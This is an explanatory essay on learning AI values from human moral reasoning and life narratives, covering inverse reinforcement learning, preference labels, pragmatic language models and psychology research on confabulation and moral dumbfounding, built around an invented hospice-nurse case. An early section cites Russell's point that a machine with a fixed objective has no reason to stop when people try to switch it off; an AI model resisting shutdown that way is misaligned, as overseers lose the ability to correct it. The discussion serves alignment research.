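# Learning AI values from recorded human moral reasoning and life narratives

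## What it means to learn values from what people say and write

Value learning means inferring what people value from evidence, so that an AI system can act on those values. The alternative is to write the values by hand, as rules or as a numerical objective for the system to maximize. The evidence can be what people do, which of two options they pick, or what they say and write about their own and other people's decisions. This last kind ranges from a one-line remark that somebody behaved badly to a full-length memoir.

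### Why designers try to learn values

Values are hard to write down well. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. They point out that hundreds of guidelines for AI already exist, but too often describe values so generally that developers must decide for themselves what the values mean for their own system. For example, two teams can both promise to respect "dignity" and build systems that behave quite differently.

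An exact objective has the opposite fault, because it omits whatever the designer forgot. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, says that anyone on the street would say they want "collision avoidance" from a self-driving car. But people want other things too, and a car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a domestic robot that is minding hungry children when the refrigerator is empty. It cooks the cat because it has information about the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value.

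Learning also leaves room for correction. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), a set of lecture slides, treats the human objective as a hidden quantity that the machine must estimate. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off, since their trying to do so is evidence that it has the objective wrong. A machine with a fixed objective has no reason to stop when people shout at it, because shouting doesn't change the objective. Russell therefore calls "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid.

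Russell also favors the word "preferences" over "values". In economics and AI, "value" usually means the desirability of anything, including pizza, whereas in ordinary speech a person's values are what they use to resolve moral dilemmas. Russell wants the technical sense, and he thinks dilemmas don't matter much for his purpose because machines could get most of them wrong without causing a catastrophe. That is fair if the purpose is human survival, but it is less comforting to someone who has to rely on a machine's answer at a difficult moment. Recorded moral reasoning is also mostly about values in the ordinary sense.

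### Conduct, comparisons and words

A demonstration is a record of someone acting in a situation. A learning system can imitate the person's actions or try to explain them. Imitation can fail when circumstances change. Russell recounts that copying the control movements expert pilots use to make model helicopters loop and spiral works badly, because the conditions never repeat exactly. His colleague Pieter Abbeel instead used an algorithm that worked out what path the pilots wanted the helicopter to follow, and it eventually flew better than they did.

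Abbeel's work is an example of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour and expresses them as a reward, a numerical score for success. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Russell illustrates the inverse method with an airline passenger who accepts a window seat without looking at the seat map. If she noticed which seat she had and was not in a hurry, a robot watching her should now think it less likely that she cares about sitting on the aisle.

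Such inferences can go wrong even when the conduct is in plain view. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell describes a person who takes money from a cash machine, steps back and does it again. Perhaps the person is trying to get round the withdrawal limit. Then a camera comes into view, and it turns out that the person is acting in a film. The difficulty is general because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

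A preference label records which of two outputs or actions a person judged better, but not why. Developers collect large numbers of these labels to train a reward model, which gives any output a single numerical score. They then use these scores to train the main system further. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values or ethical principles, so a high score does not show whether a reply was rated well for being kind, honest or merely polite.

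Words need more terms, because people talk about moral decisions in several ways:

- A verdict is a judgement that an act was right, wrong or acceptable.
- A case narrative is an account of a particular situation and what someone did in it, with or without a verdict.
- A stated reason is what a person gives as the consideration that justified or moved a decision.
- A life narrative is a person's own account of their life, or of large parts of it, as they tell it in an interview, memoir or diary.

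Conduct and words can overlap. Russell describes a surgeon who knows that a robot is learning from her, so she explains what she is doing, points out mistakes to avoid and describes what she would do if something went wrong. Standard inverse reinforcement learning cannot account for these explanations, because it assumes that she operates as she would if she were alone, when she would have no reason to give them. Russell proposes instead a theory in which the human and the machine interact and the human has a motive to teach. Most moral testimony differs from both cases, because its authors were writing for colleagues, courts, children or themselves rather than for a machine.

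### One answer at a bedside, in five forms

In an invented case, a man dying in a hospice asks his nurse late one evening whether his son has called. The son hasn't called, and the telephone has worked all day, but the nurse says the line has been bad.

Suppose a monitoring system on the ward logs the patient's condition, his question, the empty list of incoming calls and the nurse's answer. This record is a demonstration, and a system that imitates the nurse will give the same answer to the next patient in a similar position. A system that tries to infer her goal will find several that fit. She may have wanted to spare the man pain, to protect the son's good name, or to end a hard conversation because another patient was due his medication.

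Suppose a company building a chatbot for care homes shows a rater the patient's question and two possible replies, one admitting that the son has not called and the other blaming the phone line. The rater clicks on the second, and that click is a preference label. The rater might have much preferred a reply that wasn't shown, such as an offer to call the son right away.

A colleague who hears about the evening says, "She shouldn't have lied to him." This is a verdict, and it does not strictly contradict the rater's click, since someone can think one reply is better than another and still think both are wrong.

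A week later the nurse writes the case up for a discussion on the ward:

> He had asked me twice since supper. There had been no call. I said the line had been bad, because he had a day or two left and I could not see what good the truth would do him.

The passage is a case narrative, and everything after "because" is her stated reason. Thirty years on, retired, she comes back to it while telling an interviewer the story of her life:

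> I told everyone I did it for him. I think now that I couldn't stand there and watch his face. My own father had died that spring and I hadn't got there in time. After that man I always rang the family before I went in, so that I'd have something true to say.

| Form | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The act, and the circumstances in the log | Her reason, and any answer she considered and rejected |
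| Preference label | Which of two replies the rater put first | The reason, the size of the difference, and every reply not on the screen |
| Verdict | A moral judgement of the act | The grounds for it, and the facts that would have reversed it |
| Case narrative with a stated reason | The details she thought relevant, and the consideration she offers for the act | Whatever she failed to notice or preferred not to tell her colleagues |
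| Life narrative | The place of this decision among her others, and her change of mind about it | Much of the detail of the evening, after thirty years of forgetting and retelling |

The nurse's two accounts give different reasons for what she did. She may have misled her colleagues, been mistaken about her reasons at the time, or become mistaken about them since, and we can't tell which from either text.

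Even so, her words can help distinguish between explanations that fit her conduct equally well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide value learning into two unknowns: what a value amounts to in a given setting, which they call its grounding, and how much weight a person gives to each value, which they call the person's value system. (Their method estimates both from demonstrations and comparisons in two simulated settings, firefighting and the choice of a driving route, and starts from a list of relevant values that people supply.) At the bedside, one nurse might not consider a soothing remark about the telephone dishonest, while another might consider it a plain lie but tell it anyway because comfort matters more to her than honesty. Both would give the patient the same answer, so a log of that answer would not reveal the difference. The write-up for the ward offers more evidence because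 the nurse who wrote it sets the truth against the good it would do. If her account is accurate, this suggests that she knew she was departing from the truth and had weighed the drawbacks.

### The written record as evidence

In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests that a machine might learn from accounts like these, and he counts this among his reasons for optimism. He argues that examples of human behaviour are abundant. Machines can observe some directly through cameras and keyboards, and learn of others indirectly through the vast record of books, films and broadcasts, nearly all of it concerned "with people doing things (and other people being upset about it)". Even dull Sumerian and Egyptian records of trades of copper ingots for barley offer some insight into what people wanted.

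The parenthesis about people being upset adds evidence that a record of conduct alone would lack. A machine that had only the nurse's answer might take her lie for normal good practice. An angry letter from the son, or the colleague's remark, is evidence from someone other than the person who acted, and it bears on how people judge the act as well as how often they perform it. Russell (2017) had already made this point in an older set of slides with the same title, *Provably Beneficial AI*, which lists evidence of human behaviour and of human attitudes towards that behaviour.

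In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell notes that people also learn about each other from novels, which show characters' choices and sometimes give direct insight into their motives. He thinks a machine could use books to build a prior, or starting estimate, of what people in general prefer, and then refine it as it learns about a particular person.

Russell says that a machine should interpret communications as moves in a game rather than as statements of fact, because the record includes propaganda, fiction and the pronouncements of politicians. Some speakers have a reason to be truthful, others have a reason to lie, and honest ones may still be deluded. His third principle for beneficial machines is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences, and on this view writing is a kind of behaviour. The machine would then treat the nurse's "because"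 as a clue to be explained, along with her audience and her motives for addressing it, and would give her no special authority on what she valued.

A machine can learn values from a record without copying the people in it. Russell's example is an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine that studies him should learn how much he wants his children to do well, and look for a way to help that harms nobody. Similarly, a machine that studies the nurse might conclude that she cared about the patient's peace of mind, and phone the son instead of lying.

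Russell suggests where to find evidence of human values but gives no procedure for using memoirs to train a machine to act well. Researchers had, however, already built small systems that learned acceptable conduct from stories. Large language models now train on enormous quantities of human writing, so the supply of text is no longer the obstacle, but a model can learn from a text without adopting its author's values. Language models can also generate moral reasons in any quantity. A model's paragraph on why a nurse might lie to a dying man may be sensible, and may even be good training material, but it is not testimony, because no nurse is reporting a real decision.

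Learning values from human testimony raises three philosophical worries of its own. The first comes from particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on a supply of true moral principles. If particularism is correct, a system that reduces the nurse's case to a rule about lying may lose whatever made her answer right or wrong. The second is that written accounts may omit tacit values, which show in what people notice and do but which they do not or cannot state. The third is that the values people profess can differ from the values they act on, so a system that learns from their writing may acquire values they never practised.

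## What a demonstration, a preference label and a stated reason each tell a learner

Each of these worries concerns the inference from what a person did or said to what the person values. Machines usually make that inference with Bayes' rule. A learner starts with several hypotheses about what someone wants. For each one, it calculates the likelihood, which is the probability of the person's behaviour if the hypothesis were true. It then shifts its belief towards the hypotheses that made the behaviour more probable. With two hypotheses, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.80.

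### Behaviour as a choice among options

One formula covers most of the likelihoods in use, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options. To interpret a new kind of evidence, a designer has to decide what else the person could have done, and what each option amounts to as a course of behaviour. The probability of the person's choice is then

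P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the option the person chose, and r is a reward function, which scores every course of behaviour according to one hypothesis about what the person wants. The function ψ (psi) maps each option to the course of behaviour it stands for. The denominator sums over every available option c′ so that the probabilities add up to one. The exponential function, exp, gives higher-scoring options a disproportionately larger share of the probability, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the highest-scoring option. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, they almost always choose the option with the highest score.

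Someone who switches a robot off in a panic could have done nothing and let it carry on. The learner treats switching it off as choosing everything the robot had done so far, followed by standing still. The learner can therefore conclude that this person would rather have the robot stand still than finish what it was doing. The person didn't mean to teach the robot anything, and Jeon and colleagues stress that people reveal a good deal of information in this way. Shoes lined up neatly by the front door are also evidence of what someone wants, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them.

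### Demonstrations

For conduct that unfolds step by step, researchers often use a version of the formula that scores single actions:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

In this version, s is the situation, a is the action the person takes, and a′ runs over all the actions open to them. Q(s, a) is the total reward they can expect if they take action a and then carry on in their usual way, with later rewards normally counting for a little less. Suppose the nurse has only two possible answers, the soothing lie with a Q of 2 for her and the truth with a Q of 1. With β = 1 she lies 73% of the time, and with β = 5 she lies more than 99% of the time. But a careless person with a strong preference (β = 1 and a gap of 5) behaves the same way as a careful person with a mild one (β = 5 and a gap of 1), so a learner can't work out from a log of her answers which of the two she is.

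The learner also has to guess what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward. If it assumes that the nurse could have rung the son that evening, it will take her answer as a sign that she didn't want to, when the ward may have had no number for him.

A further assumption is that the demonstrator behaves in the same way throughout. Giles and Chan (2020) dropped this assumption in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. In one of their simulations, a demonstrator moved around a small grid, and the learner had to work out which of 25 possible sets of rewards the demonstrator was pursuing. A blind guess had a 4% chance of being right. When the learner mistook a demonstrator who was still learning for a practised one, or the reverse, it gave the right answer a probability of barely more than 4% after 181 demonstrations.

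When the learner had the right model, though, a demonstrator who was still learning could reveal more than a practised one. Giles and Chan imagine someone choosing between two actions that lead to an apple or a banana. If the outcome is pure chance, a practised person has no reason to favour either action, so their choices show nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple will repeat the action if they like it and switch if they don't, so their next choice reveals their taste. Similarly, the nurse says that after that evening she always rang the family first, and that change could reveal what she values.

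People also act differently when they know that someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared participants who were playing a game on coloured tiles with participants who were showing another person how to play. Those showing the game revisited a position 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those just playing. A machine that treated these revisits as ordinary play would draw the wrong conclusions from them.

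### Preference labels

When a rater compares two replies, A and B, the options are in plain view, and the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. To train a reward model, developers typically adjust the scores r to make the collected labels as probable as possible.

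The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. With β = 1, it predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher. The model therefore cannot distinguish a rater who finds both replies to the dying man excellent from one who finds both disgraceful, if the gap is the same. The colleague's verdict, "She shouldn't have lied to him", supplies some of the missing information.

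A single label also rules out less than a demonstration does. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the choice shows what they think of the robot crossing the rug, but not whether they want it to reach the goal. A person who demonstrates a path chooses it over every other path they could have shown, including those that end somewhere else, so the demonstration is informative about both. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful evidence at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

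### Words

People choose their words too, and the standard model of how they do so is the Rational Speech Acts framework from cognitive science. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), who build on it in *How to talk so AI will learn*, set it out in three steps:

Literal listener: L₀(w | u) is proportional to 1 if u is true of w, and to 0 otherwise

Speaker: S(u | w) is proportional to exp(β · ln L₀(w | u))

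Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) is proportional to S(u | w) · P(w)

Here u is what the speaker says and w is a way the world might be. The literal listener knows only what the words mean and gives equal probability to every w they allow. The speaker knows the true w and prefers words that lead this listener to give it a higher probability. Vaguer words score lower because they leave more possibilities open (ln is the natural logarithm). The pragmatic listener starts from a prior belief P(w) and updates it based on how likely the speaker would be to choose those words for each w.

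Sumers and colleagues use the example of Alice, who says she ate some of the cookies. "Some" is literally true even if she ate them all, so a literal listener would give equal weight to "some but not all" and "all". A pragmatic listener also considers that Alice could have said so if she had eaten them all. With β = 1 and even prior odds, Alice says "some" a third of the time if she ate them all and every time if she ate only some, so the pragmatic listener puts 75% probability on "some but not all".

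Jeon and colleagues show that their formula, applied to language, is equivalent to this framework. A robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stay put would have said that, so the robot should infer that they want something else.

A command specifies an action, whereas a stated reason concerns what makes an action good. Sumers and colleagues asked participants to guide tourists who were picking mushrooms. For each tourist, participants chose either an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue mushrooms are worth minus two points. Some tourists would visit a single patch that the guide could see, and others would go on to patches that nobody had seen yet. The 99 participants who passed the checks produced 2,772 messages. They favoured instructions for the single patch and descriptions for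 the longer trips, which makes sense because a description still helps when the instructed mushroom isn't there.

The team then tested how well simulated listeners would do in future patches. A listener that took the messages literally earned 0.79 points on average, while one that also inferred how far ahead the guide was thinking earned 0.94. Participants often preferred a true description even where an exaggerated one would have earned the tourist more, so a listener could safely have inferred even more from their words. But the guides had nothing to gain by misleading a tourist, and someone defending a decision to colleagues may not be as candid.

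Participants in that study picked their messages from menus, but in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people write freely. A learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, and a teacher, who could see how many points each shape was worth, sent chat messages between rounds. The researchers' program worked out how positive or negative each message was and which features it was about, then looked for the point values that would best explain those positive and negative reactions. It took "Good job" to be about whatever the robot had just collected, "Top left would have been better" to be about the objects in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" to be about yellow objects anywhere.

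Human learners averaged 44.3% of the maximum score. The simplest version of the program reached 34.7%, and a small neural network trained on the human games reached 35.0%. A version of the program with two extra rules of thumb did almost as well as people, at 42.8%, though the human learners also saw their scores and the programs did not. The first rule treats a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise. The second assumes that features the teacher doesn't mention probably don't matter, which works when the teacher wants to help and knows what matters. In the nurse's write-up, the second rule would lead a machine to conclude that her father's death had nothing to do with her answer, because she left it out.

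### Why conduct alone does not settle what someone wants

All the formulas so far treat people as noisy choosers whose errors have no pattern. Real people put things off, forget, and repeat the same misjudgements. A learner that allows for this has to estimate both what someone wants and how they go about getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observed behaviour alone cannot determine both.

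Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's way of pursuing goals as a planner, p, which turns a reward function R into a policy π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation. The learner looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives.

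Three accounts of what the nurse wants each predict her behaviour without error. She may want to do exactly what she does and be perfectly competent at it, she may want the exact opposite and always pick the action she likes least, or she may want nothing and act from fixed habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two, absurd as they are. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. The absurd explanations need little more than a description of the conduct itself, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. A sensible account of the nurse's wishes and weaknesses contains more information, so it is longer. Reversing both halves of that account, so that she wants the opposite and acts to defeat her own wishes, adds almost nothing to its length. This part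 of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning works well on many well-specified problems. But they conclude that a learner needs assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions, and that it cannot get these from observation alone.

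A stated reason can attribute an act to the planner ("I panicked") or to the goal ("I wanted to spare him"), but it is evidence only if the learner already assumes some link between motives and words. Speech is also behavior, so a full account of the nurse's conduct already includes everything she would say about it, and the theorem still applies. A nurse who always misreports her aims fits the record as well as one who reports them honestly. The learner could assume, for example, that nurses who meant to spare a patient are more likely to say so than nurses who didn't. That seems a modest assumption, and people make it about each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree on who is being irrational, and infer that they must share normative assumptions. Written excuses and criticisms are one place where a machine might learn these assumptions.

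### How much the nurse's reason is worth

The nurse may have made her remark about the phone line to spare the dying man, or to avoid a hard conversation. If a learner starts with even odds on these two explanations, the odds stay even, because both predict the remark equally well and the likelihood ratio is one. A thousand similar answers wouldn't change the odds either, as long as both explanations predicted each one equally well.

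Then she says, "I wanted to spare him." Suppose that nurses who did want to spare the patient say this with probability 0.8. What the learner should now believe depends on how often nurses who were avoiding the conversation say it as well. (All the numbers here are invented.)

| Chance of hearing this reason if she was avoiding the conversation | Ratio of likelihoods | Probability that she wanted to spare him |
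|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

In the first row, the reason is strong evidence. In the second, nurses often give it because it is flattering, so it raises the learner's probability only from 0.50 to 0.57. If both kinds of nurse are equally likely to give it, it is not evidence either way, and in the last row it counts slightly against her. Psychologists have evidence on how often people give reasons that did not move them.

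An unflattering reason can be much stronger evidence. Thirty years later she says that she couldn't stand there and watch his face. If one in fifty nurses who had acted out of kindness would say that, compared with one in five who had been avoiding the conversation, the ratio is ten to one in favour of avoidance, and the probability that she acted out of kindness falls from 0.57 to about 0.12. This calculation treats her two accounts as independent evidence, which is a generous assumption because both come from the same woman. It also assumes that she had only one of the two motives. She may well have had both, in which case the learner should estimate how much each one influenced her.

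### Adding up many accounts

A machine that learns from text will usually have many accounts, which it can combine by multiplying their likelihoods. Jeon and colleagues give the same rule for combining different kinds of evidence, with a separate β for each kind. The rule holds only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that, given a hypothesis about what people want, knowing one account doesn't make another more or less likely.

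Suppose ten nurses on the ward each give the same kind of reason after similar evenings, and the learner now wants to know whether nurses there, as a group, tell such lies mainly to spare patients or mainly to spare themselves. A learner who trusts them uses the ratio of 4 each time and gets odds of 4^10, or about a million to one, that they do it for the patients. If nurses who were sparing themselves in fact give the flattering reason with probability 0.6, the correct odds are (4/3)^10, or about 18 to one. The same mistake that raises the probability from 0.57 to 0.80 for a single nurse makes the odds almost sixty thousand times too high for ten.

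Both figures assume independence, but nurses on one ward talk to each other. If nine of them copied their wording from the tenth, the ten accounts count as only one, and the correct odds are still 4 to 3. A subtler error can occur when the learner doesn't know how honest the ward is. Suppose it thinks the rate of flattering reasons is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and that the same rate applies to everyone there. The ten accounts then justify odds of about 36 to one. A learner that applied the average rate of 0.4 to each nurse separately would reach about a thousand to one, because it would ignore that ten flattering accounts in a row are evidence of the higher rate. Accounts from people who share an audience or a motive are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts.

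Recent work has begun to combine kinds of evidence, but mostly without stated reasons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used demonstrations and comparisons together in a route-choice simulation. Value systems were harder to learn there because the values were correlated, so a route that served one value tended to serve another. The nurse example has the same problem, since one answer both comforts the patient and ends the conversation.

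### When words teach better than demonstrations

Even a sincere speaker may fail to get the point across. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested how well people teach through language and through demonstration. They paired each learner with a teacher and had the learner collect objects that differed in colour, shape and fill. Only the teacher could see which objects won or lost points. After each of ten rounds, half of the teachers sent chat messages and the other half replayed the round while the learner watched. The researchers then asked the learners which of the eight kinds of object were good.

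In the first experiment, 208 pairs worked with rules that were sometimes simple (blue is good) and sometimes combined features (filled pink shapes and hollow blue ones are good). Learners who received messages understood the rule better overall, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern in simulated agents. Demonstration worked better on easy tasks, and language did relatively better as tasks became harder.

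The second experiment, with 284 pairs, showed that written teaching depended on teacher and learner seeing the same features. This time some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colours, shapes or fill. Those who taught in writing had to send messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", and their pupils learned much less. The demonstrators were unaffected, since most of them played for the highest score, which requires no shared vocabulary. In an earlier version of the game by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), with 164 pairs, learners whose teachers wrote messages averaged 100 points when both could see the same features and 59 when they could not, which was no better than having no teacher. Learners given demonstrations averaged 98 when both could see the same features and 105 when they could not.

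Moral rules often resemble the complicated rules in this game. A nurse might tell a comforting lie only to a patient who is close to death and has no decisions left to make. She can explain this rule in a sentence, while a learner who sees only a log of her remarks might infer the simpler rule that dying patients should hear whatever comforts them. But her explanation helps only if the learner can recognise a patient who has no decisions left to make. If she is responding to something in the patient's face that she has no word for, she is in the same position as the teachers who couldn't see the colours.

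Sumers and colleagues caution that they studied one-way communication and one kind of rule, and that people still teach cooking, music and medical procedures largely by demonstration. A more important limitation for moral testimony is that the teachers could read the value of every object off a screen and earned a bonus when their pupils did well. The experiments therefore measure how well people can put into words a rule they already know and want to share. The nurse has to work out her motives from memory, and she is writing for colleagues who may think less of her if she reports those motives accurately.

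## How a decision becomes an account, and what changes on the way

Several steps separate the nurse's remark about the phone line from a text that a machine could learn from. She notices only some of what is going on in the room, and later remembers only part of that. She settles on a reason and tells it to somebody, and then someone writes it down. Each step leaves something out, and most also add something that wasn't there that evening.

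### What people notice and what they remember

People can notice something without noticing how it affects them. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely each was to help. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that Latané and Darley then asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants kept saying it hadn't. They knew others were present, so any account they wrote might have mentioned the other people, but not as a reason for failing to help. Asking someone else wouldn't have revealed the influence either, because people who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference.

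People can change their minds without remembering that they did. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. People who feel they wrote such an essay freely tend to move towards the view they argued for, as these participants did. But when Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. Similarly, a nurse who came to believe that comforting lies are acceptable might sincerely remember having always thought so. A life narrative that mentions no change of mind is therefore only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

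Explaining an event may also change how a person remembers it. By the time the nurse tells her life story, she may be remembering both what happened at the bedside and what she told her colleagues about it.

### Which reason they offer

Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people can report what caused their own choices. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position when asked to explain the choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

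The shoppers were confabulating, which means giving, in good faith, a reason that did not produce the judgement or act. A confabulated reason can still contain a true statement. In another study by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said things like "My mother uses Tide", which may well have been true.

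A third study suggests where such reasons come from. In it, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had made the extract more moving. Those who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from a general theory of what usually moves people, not by observing their own minds.

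For a learner, the agreement between the two groups matters more than the error. If a stranger would have guessed that the nurse lied to spare her patient, and she would have said so whatever her motive, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and her explanation is little evidence of her actual motive.

However, these studies don't supply a rate of confabulation to use in the nurse's calculation. Nisbett and Wilson say they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also accept that people report correctly when the real influence is prominent and plausible, and a dying man's condition is both. Unlike someone choosing between identical stockings, the nurse had several good reasons to find. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper might be right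 that she was thinking about the texture of the stockings and wrong only about what decided her choice.

Later research found people giving reasons that could not have produced their choices. In 2005 the Swedish psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how the researchers sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand, and people then explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that their choice has been switched.

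Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They asked 160 volunteers to mark on a paper survey how far they agreed with statements about general moral principles or about dilemmas then in the news. A trick with the paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the volunteers' marks unchanged. When the experimenters asked the volunteers to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal. Many of them argued clearly and coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

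Perhaps some of the volunteers had no firm view on those statements, so the survey recorded positions they hardly held. That would be a problem for anyone collecting moral opinions, because an argument for a weakly held position can read exactly like an argument for a strongly held one.

### When people have a judgement but no reason

Moral dumbfounding occurs when someone keeps a moral judgement but can't give a reason for it. In the best-known example, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports interviews with about thirty University of Virginia students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who make love once while on holiday. The siblings use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged the students' reasons for condemning them, mainly by pointing out that the story involved no harm. At the start 20% of the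 students said what the siblings did was all right, and by the end 32% did. The rest still condemned it, and some said they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong.

Jonathan Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgements come from quick feelings and that people mostly reason afterwards, to defend them. If so, a machine that learned from people's reasons would be learning from their defences. But the evidence was a single small study that had never been peer reviewed, and *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) offered a simpler explanation, that the students didn't believe the story.

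Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, the average number of reasons the students picked from a printed list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Although the students had become less willing to give reasons, their beliefs had hardly changed, and all 21 still doubted that the siblings' night together would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students said they had felt pressed to answer as they did, or thought they had to assume that the story was harmless.

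In a further study, Royzman and colleagues found that one of 53 students met their standard for being dumbfounded. To meet it, a student had to accept that the act was harmless, think that harmless acts can't be wrong, condemn the act anyway, and still hold all three views after seeing the contradiction.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or rationalizations* that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it produced the judgement. They imagine two friends who decide against a swim because it is too much effort. One then remembers that the beach will be full because of a surfing competition, and the other says "exactly". He agrees with the new reason, but it played no part in his decision.

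McHugh and colleagues therefore had 110 people first say whether breaking a moral norm for fun can be wrong when nobody is harmed, then read the story and write down their own reasons before answering any questions about harm. Later, 20 said that the siblings' act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. When the researchers excluded everyone who agreed with a principle that would condemn the act, as Royzman and colleagues had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they excluded only those who had also mentioned the principle themselves, 52 remained and 8 were dumbfounded. The results give some support to their criticism of Royzman's method, because 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong in the act had also agreed with a principle that implied it was wrong.

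The number of people counted as dumbfounded also depends on whether "it's just wrong" is accepted as a reason. In McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, counting such remarks as dumbfounded raised the rate from 20% to 32% in one sample and from 16% to 24% in another. But when Royzman and colleagues asked students to say more, all six who had begun with such a remark went on to state a rule that the siblings had broken, which a machine given only their first remarks would miss.

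By either side's figures, most people can give some reason for their judgement, even in a case that Haidt's team designed to leave them without one. They may have the fewest reasons on subjects they avoid discussing. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that dumbfounding arises where people have learned to classify an act as wrong through repetition, without discussing why, as they tend to do with taboos. If so, there would be few written reasons for a machine to learn from, however firm the judgement.

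Reasons can also be missing for more ordinary judgements. Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) gave people pairs of cases that differed in one respect and asked them to justify judging the two differently. Their judgements followed three principles:

- Harm that someone causes by acting is worse than harm they allow by doing nothing.
- Harm that someone intends as a means to an end is worse than harm they foresee as a side effect.
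- Harm that involves physical contact is worse than harm without it.

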